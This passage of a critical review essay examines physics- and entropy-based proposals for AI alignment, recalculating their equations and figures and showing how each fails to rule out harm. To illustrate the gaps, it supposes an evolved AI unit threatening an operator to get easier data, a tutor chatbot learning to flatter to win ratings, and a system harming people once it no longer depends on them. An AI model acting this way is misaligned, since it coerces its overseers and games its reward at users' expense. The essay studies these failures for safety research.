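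Kiefer also finds support in Aristotle, Kant and Buddhism, which all praise some kind of freedom from passing desires. He interprets this freedom as a local state of maximum entropy, in which no short-lived impulse controls what the agent does. This is a plausible description of a calm person, but it doesn't ensure good values. Even a tossed coin, which has no values, is free of passing desires, and a calm person can still have terrible principles, which Kant's categorical imperative was meant to rule out.

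Kiefer acknowledges that the condition guarantees little. On his account, plankton are deeply aligned with human beings. He doesn't think this refutes the account, but he accepts that agreement on specific goals also depends on similar scales of agency, culture and learning. He calls entropic motivation "at least necessary" for genuine alignment.

Kiefer therefore offers a physical condition for having values, but does not define good values in physical terms. A torturer's brain meets the condition as well as a nurse's does. Making a machine meet it might turn a tool with no desires into an agent with its own ambitions. Kiefer recognises the danger of self-interested machines and urges great caution about creating complex artificial life.

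### Making harm cost energy

Two proposals from 2026 look to physical constraints for safety without first asking whether a machine really values anything. Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, proposes to evolve AI in a simulated ecology instead of training it towards a goal. He calls this change the "OMEGA Shift". Small neural networks would live on a grid and feed on streams of data, including text, number sequences and waves. Each network, or "unit", would have an energy budget E that changes at every step:

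E(next) = E + αCV − βK − γ

C = (size of input / number of active nodes) × e^(−prediction error)

V is the amount of data the unit processes, K is the energy the computation uses, and γ is the fixed amount of energy the unit uses to stay alive. The researcher chooses α, β and γ. A unit that predicts its data accurately with few nodes gains energy and can reproduce, while one that runs out of energy disappears. Zare hopes that this will create conditions in which "harmful behavior is energetically unsustainable".

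This energy is a number in a program, and Zare says that the researcher stipulates the rules. More importantly, the equation has no term for people. Take a unit with 10 inputs and 5 active nodes, and let α be 1, V be 10 and the total costs be 13. With a prediction error of 0.5, it gains about 12.1, so it slowly runs out of energy. Suppose a much more capable descendant with the same budget threatens an operator into supplying easier data, which cuts its error to 0.1. It now gains 18.1, which exceeds its costs, so harming the operator is what makes it sustainable.

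Zare argues that units can't hack a reward because there is no human intention for the energy equation to misrepresent. But the researcher presumably still wants the system to be safe. Zare also discusses ways units might game the equation, such as deleting most of their nodes or memorising short patterns, and relies on further features of the simulation to prevent this. These count as gaming only because he wants the units to become intelligent, so what the equation rewards differs from what he wants.

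Tierra, an earlier digital ecology that Zare builds on, offers some evidence that such systems may not prevent harm. Programs competing for computer time evolved into parasites, which benefited from harming other programs, though they did not harm people. Zare has yet to run experiments, and none of his six predictions concerns harm to people. He acknowledges that the framework does not guarantee safe behaviour. A researcher could add an energy penalty for harm, but would need a way to measure harm, and the units could learn to game that measure.

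### Safety as stable coupling

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) uses real physical quantities. It defines a system's intelligence as the work the system brings about divided by the information it processes irreversibly, and argues that physics pushes intelligent systems to preserve themselves. Suppose a system does 100 units of work while irreversibly processing 50 nats, a ratio of 2. If it destroys 20 bits of its own useful structure and has to rebuild them, it must irreversibly process at least another 13.9 nats, and the ratio falls to at most about 1.6.

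The penalty applies to damage the system does to itself. Harming people reduces the ratio only if the system depends on them, for instance for repairs, and the penalty disappears once it has robots that do the repairs as efficiently. Even while the system depends on people, that dependence protects them only weakly. An egg farmer needs hens to keep laying, but can still keep them in tiny cages.

Fagan acknowledges that self-preservation is not enough and that the harder cases are highly intelligent systems that succeed in preserving themselves. He proposes "symbiotic" coupling between people and machines. For each partner, he takes the ratio of the goal-directed work it supports to the information it preserves, measured in nats, and calls this ratio "consciousness" in a purely operational sense. Coupling is symbiotic if neither partner's ratio falls and at least one rises.

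Oddly for a standard of human welfare, the inequality can count a coupling as symbiotic even when the person does less and retains less. Suppose a woman supports 100 units of work with 50 nats of preserved information, a ratio of 2. After she starts working with an AI, she supports 90 units with 30 nats, so her ratio rises to 3. The coupling counts as symbiotic if the AI's ratio hasn't fallen. Fagan clearly wants AI to help people flourish and not to erode their minds, but the inequality doesn't require it. The inequality also depends on which work counts as goal-directed, and physics doesn't determine the goals.

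He also proposes upper limits on how much work a system can bring about per second and how much information it can irreversibly process. These limits could make a runaway system less dangerous, but he does not derive the numbers from what people can safely tolerate. A system can also cause harm with little power. A machine limited to 1,000 watts could not run a 2,000-watt kettle, but it could still swap the labels on two pill bottles.

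## Alignment as entropy: the "Second Law of Intelligence"

Zare and Fagan wanted to use physics to penalize harm. In *The Second Law of Intelligence*, Fadli (2025) makes the bolder claim that misalignment is a kind of entropy that rises unless people keep working against it. In a second paper that year, *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models*, he tried to measure this entropy in well-known language models.

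### Entropy over goals

Fadli starts with a list of n goals that a system might be pursuing, each with a probability p. An AI chess tutor, for example, might be trying to teach its pupils or to flatter them. "Ethical entropy" is Shannon's formula applied to the list:

S = −Σ p(g) ln p(g)

A tutor evenly split between teaching and flattering has an entropy of 0.69 nats, one with a 90/10 split has 0.325, and one with a single goal has zero. Fadli writes that zero represents perfect alignment "if that goal is the intended one". The formula gives zero both to a tutor that always teaches and to one that always flatters, so somebody has to know which goal was intended.

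The probabilities are also hard to estimate. Fadli suggests inferring them from behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the results of this method depend on what the observer assumes about how the system makes decisions.

Fadli insists that the analogy with thermodynamics "is not merely metaphorical". He reasons that ethical entropy counts the goals that fit an agent's observed behaviour, much as thermodynamic entropy counts molecular arrangements. Both measure a spread of possibilities, but goals are not microscopic states of a physical system. Fadli also defines an "alignment energy" modelled on free energy. Its temperature is proportional to the noise in training, and its "Boltzmann constant" is a scaling factor that gives the result units of energy.

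### Does it have to rise?

The "Second Law of Intelligence" states that without persistent corrective feedback, ethical entropy never falls:

dS/dt ≥ 0

Fadli's proof concerns systems trained by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce a "loss", a numerical score for how badly the model is doing. The method estimates each adjustment from a small random batch of data, which adds noise. The change in entropy therefore has two parts, one from the loss and one from the noise.

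The part from the loss is −η ∇S · ∇L, where η is the size of the adjustments and L is the loss. It is positive if reducing the loss raises the entropy and negative if it lowers the entropy. Fadli acknowledges that this part depends on how well the loss matches the true objective. He then includes it in a rate of "entropy production", σ, which he takes to be zero or more, so he assumes the sign he set out to prove.

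Suppose the chess tutor is equally likely to teach or flatter, and its loss penalises flattery. Training might raise the probability of teaching to 99%, which would lower the entropy from 0.69 to 0.06 nats. Fadli could reply that this loss is corrective feedback, so the theorem doesn't apply. But suppose the loss is instead based on pupils' star ratings, and pupils like flattery. Training might then raise the probability of flattery to 99%, and the entropy would fall by the same amount, although the tutor would be much worse. Fadli lists this sort of exploitation of a badly chosen target as a *source* of entropy. If "corrective feedback" means anything that lowers the entropy, the law is true by definition and we can't learn anything about alignment from it.

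Fadli is also wrong that the noise always raises the entropy on average. If the probability of teaching is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is a single parameter, then at a probability of 90%, moving x up or down by 1 at random raises the average entropy from 0.325 to about 0.354 nats. But at 50%, moving x by 1 in either direction lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.58 nats. The entropy of n goals can't exceed ln n, so when it is at that maximum, noise can only reduce it.

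He also gives the intuitive argument that far more parameter settings produce misaligned behaviour than aligned behaviour, so a system that wanders among them will probably end up misaligned, much as a gas fills a room. However, parameters don't wander freely like gas molecules, because the loss steers them during training. This is how training finds the rare settings that make a language model produce English, even though nearly all settings produce gibberish.

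The second law in physics is also more carefully qualified. *How small can Maxwell's demon be?*, a 2023 study of electronic circuits, gives the version for a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings. The system's entropy can fall if the entropy of the surroundings rises by at least as much, as happens with a freezer. Fadli's "alignment work" corresponds to the freezer's electricity, but a trainer can lower a model's ethical entropy without ethical entropy having to rise anywhere else.

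In experiments on real training, entropy has both fallen and risen. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers to mathematics problems. Its entropy collapsed with the default settings but increased when they raised one limit on the size of the updates from 0.2 to 0.28. They measured entropy over the model's next word, not over its goals, so this doesn't refute Fadli directly. But *LightReasoner* (2025) gives a general rule for simple cases: entropy falls when training rewards options that are already likely and can rise when it rewards unlikely ones. The rule doesn't depend on the options being words.

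### A threshold of 13.6

Fadli next calculates how much alignment work, γ, a system needs to remain stable:

γ_crit = (λ_max / 2) ln N

N is the number of parameters. λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which roughly measures how strongly the model responds to the most sensitive combination of parameter changes. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a λ_max of 1.2, the threshold is 0.6 × 22.67, or about 13.6. (Fadli also lists thresholds of 29.58 and 37.78 for two larger systems, where his formula gives 29.1 and 37.0.)

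Under the formula, adding 7 billion parameters connected to nothing would raise the model's threshold from 13.6 to 14.0, even though the model would behave exactly as before. Fadli accepts that the dependence on ln N needs a more rigorous justification.

To test the theory, he simulated a "7B-parameter model" over 10,000 training steps, starting from an entropy of 0.32 nats. In 20 runs with no alignment work, the entropy rose to an average of 1.69 ± 1.08 nats. In 20 runs with γ set to 20.4, 1.5 times the threshold, it fell to 0.00 ± 0.00.

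The simulation didn't include a language model. A program solved Fadli's own equation for the entropy, which he writes in the second paper as

dS/dt = σ − γ

In this equation, γ lowers the entropy by construction, so a large γ was bound to give low entropy. The runs could have revealed a coding mistake, but they could not show that any AI system behaves this way.

They do reveal a problem with the threshold. According to the equation, entropy stops rising once γ equals σ. Without alignment work, entropy rose by 1.37 nats over 10,000 steps of 0.01 time units each, so σ averaged about 0.014. A γ of 0.014 should therefore have been enough to cancel it, but the threshold is about a thousand times higher.

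Fadli's statistics have problems too. He reports a t value of 14.2 (ignoring the sign) for the difference between the two sets of runs. If the spreads are standard deviations, t is 1.69 / (1.08 / √20), or about 7.0. If they are standard errors, it is about 1.6. He also reports that noise alone raised the entropy to 1.12 nats, a badly chosen target alone raised it to 0.89, and both together raised it to 1.69, which he suggests shows that the two interact. But measured from the starting point of 0.32, the separate increases of 0.80 and 0.57 add up to exactly the combined increase of 1.37, as we would expect if the two didn't interact.

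### Sorting answers into five classes

Fadli acknowledges that the simulation is a simplified abstraction, and the second paper is an improvement because it uses real models' answers. It replaces the list of goals with five classes of answer:

1. helpful and aligned
2. helpful but misaligned
3. proper refusal of a harmful request
4. needless refusal of a harmless request
5. off-topic or irrelevant

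Three annotators labelled 1,500 answers, and Fadli trained a small language model, T5, to reproduce their labels. It matched their labels 94.2% of the time on validation data. He then generated 100 answers to each of 100 prompts, half from a test of truthfulness and half from a collection of harmful requests. The trained model sorted the answers into the five classes, and Fadli calculated the entropy from the proportions in each class.

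"Base" models, which in principle have had no training to follow instructions or human preferences, averaged 0.70 nats. Their tuned counterparts averaged 0.12 nats, 83% less. For Llama 3, Fadli compared the public base and tuned versions. He had no true base models for Claude 3.5 or Gemini 1.5, so he used Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which he describes as earlier or less safety-optimised versions. He says these comparisons show only relative differences. Oddly, given these substitutions, the "base" models in all four families drifted at almost the same rate, 0.012 or 0.013 nats per interaction.

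Entropy couldn't have risen at that rate for the whole experiment. A drift of 0.013 nats per step for 1,000 steps adds up to 13 nats, but the entropy of five classes can't exceed ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. Even a model that started at zero entropy would reach the maximum after about 124 steps. In Fadli's own case study of a chatbot, entropy rose from 0.32 to 0.68 nats over 500 interactions. That is about 0.0007 nats per interaction, or about one-eighteenth of the reported rate per step.

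The discrepancy may arise because Fadli simulated the 1,000 steps and *assumed* a constant rate of entropy production for the base models. It is also unclear why the models should drift steadily. In the theory, entropy changes because training changes the parameters, but talking to a finished model doesn't change its parameters. A long conversation can still change how a model behaves, because earlier messages influence later answers, but this effect is unrelated to noise in training.

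Fadli calculates a tuned model's "effective alignment work" by subtracting its drift from the base model's, which gives about 0.013 nats per step. A program that answered every prompt with "Hello" wouldn't drift, so it would get full credit for alignment work. The 0.013 figure is about a thousandth of the 13.6 threshold, yet the tuned models were stable. The two papers count different kinds of steps, training updates in one and interactions in the other, so the numbers may not be comparable. In that case, the threshold can't be used to estimate how much alignment work a deployed model needs.

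The gap between 0.70 and 0.12 nats doesn't depend on the drift calculation and may well be real, but tuned models could have lower entropy because they repeat themselves. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) asked a base model and its tuned version 200 questions from the same truthfulness test, ten times each. All ten answers, correct or not, had essentially the same content for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the tuned one. The size of the effect varied widely between model families. Liu traces it to training on preferences, while *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) finds it earlier, after training on example answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are too varied instead. Fadli's tuned models could still have given better answers, but their lower entropy doesn't establish that.

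### The quack gets a perfect score

Suppose someone asks four AI advisers 100 times how much of a common painkiller is dangerous.

| Adviser | Answers | Ethical entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 100% aligned help | 0 |
| Quack | 100% misaligned help | 0 |
| Cautious | 50% aligned help, 50% proper refusal | 0.69 |
| Mostly reliable | 90% aligned help, 10% misaligned help | 0.33 |

The quack scores the same as the reliable adviser and better than the cautious one, even though the cautious adviser's answers are all acceptable. Fadli suggests that regulators could set a maximum of 0.2 nats. The quack would pass, while the cautious adviser and the mostly reliable one would fail.

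Entropy may be a reasonable proxy for alignment in today's tuned assistants. If they rarely give bad advice every time, low entropy will usually go with good behaviour. The proxy would be least reliable for a system that consistently pursued the wrong goal, which is the case that worries alignment researchers most.

The class labels already contain the word "aligned", and the annotators decided which answers deserved it using a standard that Fadli wrote down in words. If we swapped the labels "aligned" and "misaligned" throughout, every entropy would stay the same. Once we have trustworthy labels, we can count the aligned answers without calculating any entropy. The four advisers would then score 100%, 0%, 100% and 90%, which is a much more sensible ranking.

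### What 0.70 nats would be in joules

Multiplying 0.70 nats by Boltzmann's constant and a temperature of 300 K gives

1.380649 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.70 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules,

which is about the Landauer bound for one bit. Gamal Eldin (2026), in *Descriptive versus Regulatory Uncertainty in Bounded Predictive Systems*, estimates that an A100, a processor widely used for AI, draws about 400 watts while running a language model. In one second, it uses about 1.4 × 10²³ times as much energy as the 0.70 nats would represent.

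The probabilities describe classes of answer, not states of the chip, so the tiny number isn't the heat given off by misalignment. Gamal Eldin points out that the minimum energy needed to erase a word is the same whether the word is right or wrong. The same presumably goes for kind and cruel words.

"Alignment work" isn't work in the physical sense either. At 300 K, 0.013 nats would be about 5 × 10⁻²³ joules per interaction, far less energy than it takes to provide human feedback.

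### Kim's curve

In *The Curve Was Stable. The Judgment Was Not*, Ryan SangBaek Kim (2026) studies a related question more carefully, namely when a language model stops dealing with a conflict between two norms, such as protecting someone's privacy and preventing harm. A good answer may recommend one side but explains what would be lost. In a "collapsed" answer, the model contradicts itself, falls back on generic safety language or offers reassurance without mentioning the conflict.

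Kim wrote 60 scenarios at five levels of conflict and collected more than 9,000 answers from three families of models. He varied the models' personas and the randomness of their word choices. He then fitted a curve based on the work of the physicist Hendrik Kramers, who calculated how often a particle jostled by heat escapes over an energy barrier. Kim treats the model's randomness as heat and its collapse as escape.

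The curve fitted well, with an adjusted R² of 0.93 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit. Its slope was about the same for all three families. Collapse became more likely as entropy increased, which isn't very surprising, since a model that picks its words more randomly tends to become incoherent.

Three trained human raters each judged whether 1,500 answers had collapsed, and they agreed little more often than chance would predict. Pairs of raters agreed about 57% of the time, but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.04 to 0.05. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement about 55% of the time. Kim settled disagreements by majority and adjudication. He says they may reflect real differences in values, but also ambiguity, different thresholds or error.

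In an earlier essay, *The Affective Thermodynamic Relationship*, Kim asked whether emotion and conflict obey the same physical laws as energy and entropy, and wrote that the analogy "is not poetic; it is structural". He now says that he is "not proposing a physical thermodynamics of language models". He adds that entropy and the variance of the model's sampling express the same calibrated relationship, so they aren't separate discoveries, and that three families of models don't establish a universal constant. He also lists results that would count against his claim, such as the pattern disappearing in an analysis that allowed for differences between the 60 scenarios.

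Kim is right to be cautious, because the curve predicts a label that trained people could barely agree on and that doesn't measure whether the advice was good. A model could describe both sides of a dilemma well and then recommend the wrong one. Fadli's annotators agreed far more, with a kappa of 0.87, but they were sorting answers into classes that already had "aligned" and "misaligned" in their names, and people can apply the wrong standard consistently.

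### Entropy as an alarm

An entropy measure can still help detect that a model's behavior has changed. If a model has refused a dangerous request 100 times out of 100 and now complies 10 times out of 100, its entropy rises from zero to 0.325 nats, which is a reason to investigate. The method uses only the model's answers, so outsiders can apply it to models whose inner workings are secret.

Fadli's alarm would go off far too often. It generates 50 answers to each new prompt and sounds if their entropy differs from that of the previous prompt's answers by more than 0.001 nats. If all 50 answers to one prompt fall into the same class, and one answer to the next prompt falls into a different class, the entropy changes by 0.098 nats, nearly a hundred times the limit. The alarm also responds to falls in entropy, so an improvement could trigger automatic retraining.

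It would also miss some of the worst changes. If an update turned the reliable adviser into the quack, the entropy would be zero before and after. This worry is realistic because companies update their models without changing the names. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers deliberately trained models on medical advice containing various amounts of subtle harm. The instrument tracks aspects of behaviour separately, because a single overall score would have missed a change that was concentrated in some of them. It also accounts for an unchanged model giving different answers on different runs, and when it finds no change, it reports how large a change it could have missed.

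Entropy can't detect some changes in which answers a model gives most often. A model that goes from 80% support and 20% opposition to the reverse has an entropy of 0.50 nats before and after. It therefore helps to track which answers become more common as well as how varied they are. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts* for models' stances on topics such as immigration. When they trained a small Llama 3 model on one set of conversations, the share of neutral answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. On another dataset, the main change was a 15-point rise in supportive answers.

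Fadli's second paper contains a better tool, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions class by class. He uses it to compare tuned models with base models, but an operator could also use it to compare this week's answers with last week's. It would immediately detect a change from the reliable adviser to the quack, but it would respond just as strongly to the reverse change, so a person would still have to read some of the answers to tell which had happened.

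## Value as progress per unit of resource: efficiency and what it leaves out

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Fadli used to compare models, is central to a more ambitious theory in Qian's *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026). Qian defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a scarce resource into progress towards its goal, and sets aside morality, prices and psychology, much as Shannon set aside the meaning of messages. The resource could be free energy, but it could also be money, computing time or attention. In this sense, a locksmith who opens ten doors an hour creates more value than one who opens five, and the same is true of burglars, because the definition ignores whether the goal is good.

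### Why the formula has a logarithm

Suppose an agent divides a resource among several activities, each with a weight k for how much it matters to the agent's goal. Qian assumes three axioms.

1. Each extra unit spent on an activity adds value, but less than the unit before.
2. Activities that don't interact contribute separately, so their values add up.
3. Multiplying what an activity receives by some factor changes its value by an amount that depends on the factor but not on the starting level.

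The third axiom does most of the work. If going from one hour to two adds as much value as going from two to four, or from four to eight, then value must be a logarithm:

V = k₁ ln e₁ + k₂ ln e₂ + …

where e₁ and e₂ are the amounts that each activity receives. The best division is in proportion to the weights. A student with 12 hours to revise, who gives maths a weight of 3 and history a weight of 1, should spend 9 hours on maths and 3 on history. This scores 7.69, while an even split scores 7.17.

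Under the axioms, a student who skips history altogether gets an infinitely bad score, however little history matters, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Qian accepts that the theory doesn't cover all-or-nothing goals, or goals that an agent can fully satisfy. Many moral goals are of these kinds. Keeping half of a promise doesn't usually achieve half of its purpose, and someone who has killed nobody has fully satisfied the goal of not killing.

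### Potential minus waste

Qian next lets the resource compound, so an agent that makes progress has more of it in the next round. The model is a series of bets. In each round, the agent splits its whole budget between the possible states of the world, and only the money on the state that occurs pays out. The odds come from a baseline belief r. If there are only two states and r gives them equal chances, a winning stake doubles.

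If the agent bets in proportion to its beliefs p, and the true probabilities are q, the logarithm of its budget grows on average by

G = D(q‖r) − D(q‖p)

per round. D(q‖r) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of q ln(q/r) over the states. Qian calls D(q‖r) the available potential, because it measures how far the truth departs from the baseline. D(q‖p) is dissipation, the growth an agent loses because its beliefs are wrong.

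Take a world with two states whose true odds are 80/20, and a 50/50 baseline.

| Agent's beliefs | Potential (nats) | Waste (nats) | Growth per round (nats) | 100 units after 8 common and 2 rare outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 | 100 |
| 80/20 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 687 |
| 99/1 | 0.19 | 0.43 | −0.24 | 9 |

The agent that believes the odds are 99/1 is right about which state is more likely, but it loses most of its money and does worse than an agent with no opinion, because each rare outcome leaves it with 2% of its budget.

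Better information raises growth, but a tip can add no more growth per round than the mutual information between the tip and the world. For example, if two states are equally likely and a tip names the right one 90% of the time, it can add at most 0.368 nats per round. Qian credits this limit to earlier work on gambling, which began with the engineer J. L. Kelly in 1956.

### The same sum in joules

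Whether these nats have anything to do with energy depends on what the agent is betting on. Vinkler, Permuter and Merhav (2014), in *Analogy between gambling and measurement-based work extraction*, showed that Kelly's formulas also describe an engine consisting of one molecule in a box. If a measurement gives the right half of the box 90% of the time, the engine can extract up to 0.368kT of work on average. (They leave out the cost of erasing the record of the measurement, which by the Landauer bound is more than the engine gains.)

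*Adversarial Thermodynamics* (Arcos, Faist and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with no measurement, in which Qian's split applies to physical work. Suppose a partition divides the box in half, and the molecule is on the left 80% of the time. The operator slides the partition to a new position without looking. The average work extracted is kT times the difference between potential and waste. At 300 K, sliding the partition until 80% of the box is on the left yields 8.0 × 10⁻²² joules on average. Sliding it to 99% takes 9.8 × 10⁻²² joules on average, because when the molecule is on the right, the operator has to squeeze it into 1% of the box.

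But joules add up from round to round, whereas a gambler's money multiplies. A gambler who maximised the average payout would bet everything on the more likely state and soon be ruined, which is why Kelly used the logarithm. An engine operator can maximise average work, which makes 80% the best position. A more cautious operator might stop at two-thirds, where the average would fall to 6.2 × 10⁻²² joules but a bad round would lose less than half as much work. Physics determines the average and the risk at each position, but the operator has to decide how much risk to accept.

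### The clinic and the poisoner

Suppose 80% of the people in a town have one version of a liver enzyme and 20% have another. A clinic stocks two medicines, each of which works with only one version, and a poisoner stocks two poisons with the same limitation. Both must divide their budgets before they know which version the next person has, and both get back twice what they spent on the substance that works.

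If the clinic believes the probabilities are 80/20, it gains 0.19 nats a round, and if it believes they are 99/1, it loses 0.24. The poisoner's figures are identical because the formula contains only the true probabilities, the agent's beliefs and the baseline, none of which depends on whether the person recovers or dies.

An overconfident poisoner wastes money and runs out, which is good for the neighbours. If someone corrected the poisoner's beliefs, "value" in Qian's sense would rise and more people would die.

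Qian openly says that value is relative to a goal, and compares this to motion being relative to a frame of reference. The comparison is only partly helpful. A passenger on a train and someone on the platform can give different speeds for the same suitcase and both be right. But when the doctor and the poisoner disagree about what to aim for, most people think the poisoner is wrong.

Qian also concedes that nobody can add up or compare the values of agents with different goals, and suggests that such agents coordinate through a price. In the theory, agents trade a resource until each has an amount proportional to its total goal weight. If the poisoner's weights add up to 4 and the clinic's to 2, the poisoner ends up with 40 of 60 units of a shared resource, because the price reflects how much each of them wants it.

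### Two things called misalignment

Qian writes that the theory identifies misalignment with measurable waste. The misalignment here is between an agent's beliefs and the world, measured by D(q‖p), so a poisoner whose beliefs are accurate has none.

Later in the same paper, misalignment is the distance between the agents' goals and a target goal k*, towards which a "principal", such as a developer, pulls them. This is much closer to what alignment researchers usually mean. Qian considers a population in which agents that capture more resources gain influence, and derives where its average goal settles. In one dimension,

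distance from target = (variance of goals × pull of rewards) / strength of correction

Suppose the goal is flattery, measured as the share of effort a group of chatbots puts into it, and the target is zero. With a variance of 0.04, a reward pull of 0.5 and a correction strength of 0.1, the group settles at 20% flattery. Doubling the correction strength reduces this to 10%, but removing the reward for flattery reduces it to zero. Qian concludes that developers should fix incentives before they spend more on oversight.

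That may well be good advice, but it would be equally good for a company that wanted its chatbots to flatter people all the time, because the equation works for any target.

Qian writes that beliefs have a target that the world supplies, the true probabilities, but that "reality contains no fact about what ought to be valued", so people can only control goals or select among them. Qian presents this as Hume's is-ought gap appearing in the equations, and cites Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about inferring goals from behaviour. However, the equations contain no target for goals because Qian didn't put one in. Someone who believes in moral facts could reply that there is such a target and the theory omits it. Either way, the theory doesn't supply the target, so it can't define alignment in the sense that matters for the poisoner.

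### What the tests on language models found

Qian tested the theory on ten language models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. The models answered three sets of questions, including one that asked them to sort news stories by topic. Qian used the tally of right and wrong answers to calculate the mutual information between each model's choices and the correct ones. Models with more mutual information were nearly always more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The high correlation is unsurprising because both figures come from the same tally.

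The test on fresh questions is more informative. Qian used one batch of questions to work out how far to trust each answer, then calculated how fast a budget would have grown on another batch. Each extra nat of mutual information went with about 0.94 nats of extra growth, or 0.95 after Qian added tests of mathematical reasoning, step-by-step procedures and programming. So a model's pattern of mistakes on some questions was a good guide to its mistakes on similar ones, but the same result could come from questions about how to poison people.

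In an earlier test with four models, the smallest gained 0.92 nats per question with well-calibrated beliefs and lost 3.26 with overconfident ones. But Qian constructed both sets of beliefs from the tallies, without asking the model for its confidence. The loss therefore shows the effect of treating the model's answers as almost certain, which is useful to know, but it doesn't measure any goal the model had.

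Qian then used Claude Opus 4.8 to test two predictions about groups of agents, and specified in advance what would count as failure. The prediction about information held up. For example, if one signal is a random bit and another shows only whether that bit matches the answer, each is worthless alone, but together they reveal the answer. The agents worked this out, and the pair was worth far more than the two signals' separate values added together.

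The formula for the distance from the target did not apply in any of the 72 runs, because it requires agents whose goals stay varied and their goals bunched together too tightly. Qian withdrew it as a claim about real AI systems and kept it only as mathematics. In some of these runs, reducing the reward for straying brought every group to the target, while stronger correction had no effect. This result fits the advice about incentives, but Qian hadn't predicted it and reports it as exploratory.

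### Bits per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose two measures of output per unit of energy. One divides the information an agent learns about its environment by the energy it uses. The other divides the agent's control, measured as empowerment, by energy used. A switch that reliably turns a lamp on or off gives its user one bit of control, so if using it takes 2 joules, it scores 0.5 bits per joule. A switch that opens a trapdoor under someone's chair could get the same score, because the measure doesn't account for whether the effect is harmful.

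Because these measures use energy, they are more physical than Qian's and can be compared with the Landauer bound, which corresponds to about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature. Takahashi and Hayashi compare two language models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and one billion parameters. The larger model took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more to train. It could compress a billion tokens of text (words or parts of words) into about 450 million fewer bits, a reduction of about 0.1 bits per joule of extra training energy.

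But this figure depends on our choice to test the models on a billion tokens. If we tested both on two billion tokens of similar text, the saving would double, the training energy would stay the same, and the score would be 0.2. The score also depends on what we count as part of the system. If someone supplies blank memory from outside and nobody counts the energy needed to blank it, the score for learning can be made arbitrarily high.

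For reasons like these, Takahashi and Hayashi call the numbers "benchmark-relative rather than universal". They also treat the choice of what the agent should learn about as part of the benchmark, because a complicated environment may have no single correct description. A program that learned which pensioners fall for which scams would score well on a benchmark that tested for that knowledge. The measures can be used to compare two machines at the same task, but not to judge whether the task was worth doing.

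### The best fit can be worth nothing

Qian equates training a model to predict better with reducing wasted value. In *Thermodynamics of Learning*, Sudo (2026) proves that fitting the data and gaining value don't always coincide, even if we measure value in joules.

Sudo defines the value of a memory by comparing two devices facing the same future tasks. One can read the memory, and the other can't but has made the best possible plan without it. The value is the extra work the first device can extract on average.

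Suppose a record contains one bit giving the position of a molecule and eight bits of random junk. A device with room for eight bits must copy either the useful bit or the junk. Copying the junk stores more information about the record, eight bits instead of one. But if the only future task is to extract work from the molecule, only the useful bit has any value, and it is worth kT ln 2 of work.

The same thing can happen even when all the data are relevant to something, rather than random. In another of Sudo's examples, a device can store only one bit, either one that helps with task A or one that helps with task B. If A makes up 90% of the tasks in training, the bit for A is the better choice. If the proportions are then reversed, that bit is worth only a ninth of what it was worth in training. A device can also waste its memory on facts it could look up, like a traveller who memorises a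 timetable that hangs on the station wall.

These proofs refute the claim that a better fit always means more value. But they cover only small, idealised devices, and they don't show how often fit and value diverge in practice. Sudo doesn't claim that they explain how real AI systems learn.

A memory's value also depends on which future tasks we count, so, as Sudo notes, it has no absolute value in this framework. Adding one task that uses the junk bits would make them valuable, just as the code for a neighbour's burglar alarm is valuable to someone who plans to break in.

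### Useful for what?

Djordjevic's *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) tries to define intelligence in a way that separates useful information from junk. Inspired by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's semantic information, he counts only information that bears on whether a system survives or reaches its goal, and divides the amount the system gains by the energy it dissipates.

In his toy example, each situation has two random bits. One determines which action keeps the agent going, and the other is irrelevant. Three agents train on eight situations. A rule learner stores the relevant bit, a memoriser stores both, and a third agent stores only the irrelevant one. Energy is measured in units of the Landauer bound. The rule learner gains one useful bit for 16 units and scores 0.0625. The memoriser needs 24 units for the same bit and scores 0.042. The third agent uses 16 units and scores zero.

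If the goal changes so that the other bit determines the right action, the third agent scores 0.0625 and the rule learner scores zero, even though the stored bits and the energy used stay the same. Djordjevic acknowledges that the criterion of survival or success is "a parameter of the framework, not something derived from physics alone". For AI systems, he expects people to supply it, as goals or safety constraints.

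In *Cognitive Work and AI Safety*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet describes "cognitive work" as directed changes in the world's information that are unlikely to happen by chance. The changes don't have to be useful. If a student has no idea which of four answers to a chemistry question is right, and a language model persuades her that it is either A or B, her uncertainty falls from two bits to one, even if the right answer is C. Murfet points out that a model pushes people in the direction of its own biases, which isn't always towards the truth.

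One reader objected that the analogy with physical work is superficial, because cognitive work has no laws like those of thermodynamics and people can copy an algorithm freely. Murfet replied that information theory supplies the laws. Information theory defines the student's one bit precisely, but it has no conservation law that would stop a copied model from doing the same work again.

Murfet mainly uses the idea to measure how much a system can change. Its neutrality between good and harmful change is an advantage here, because a harmful system can change a lot. He compares a data centre full of capable models to a reactor under high pressure, which calls for strong safety measures whether or not anyone means harm.

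### A freezer is also a heater

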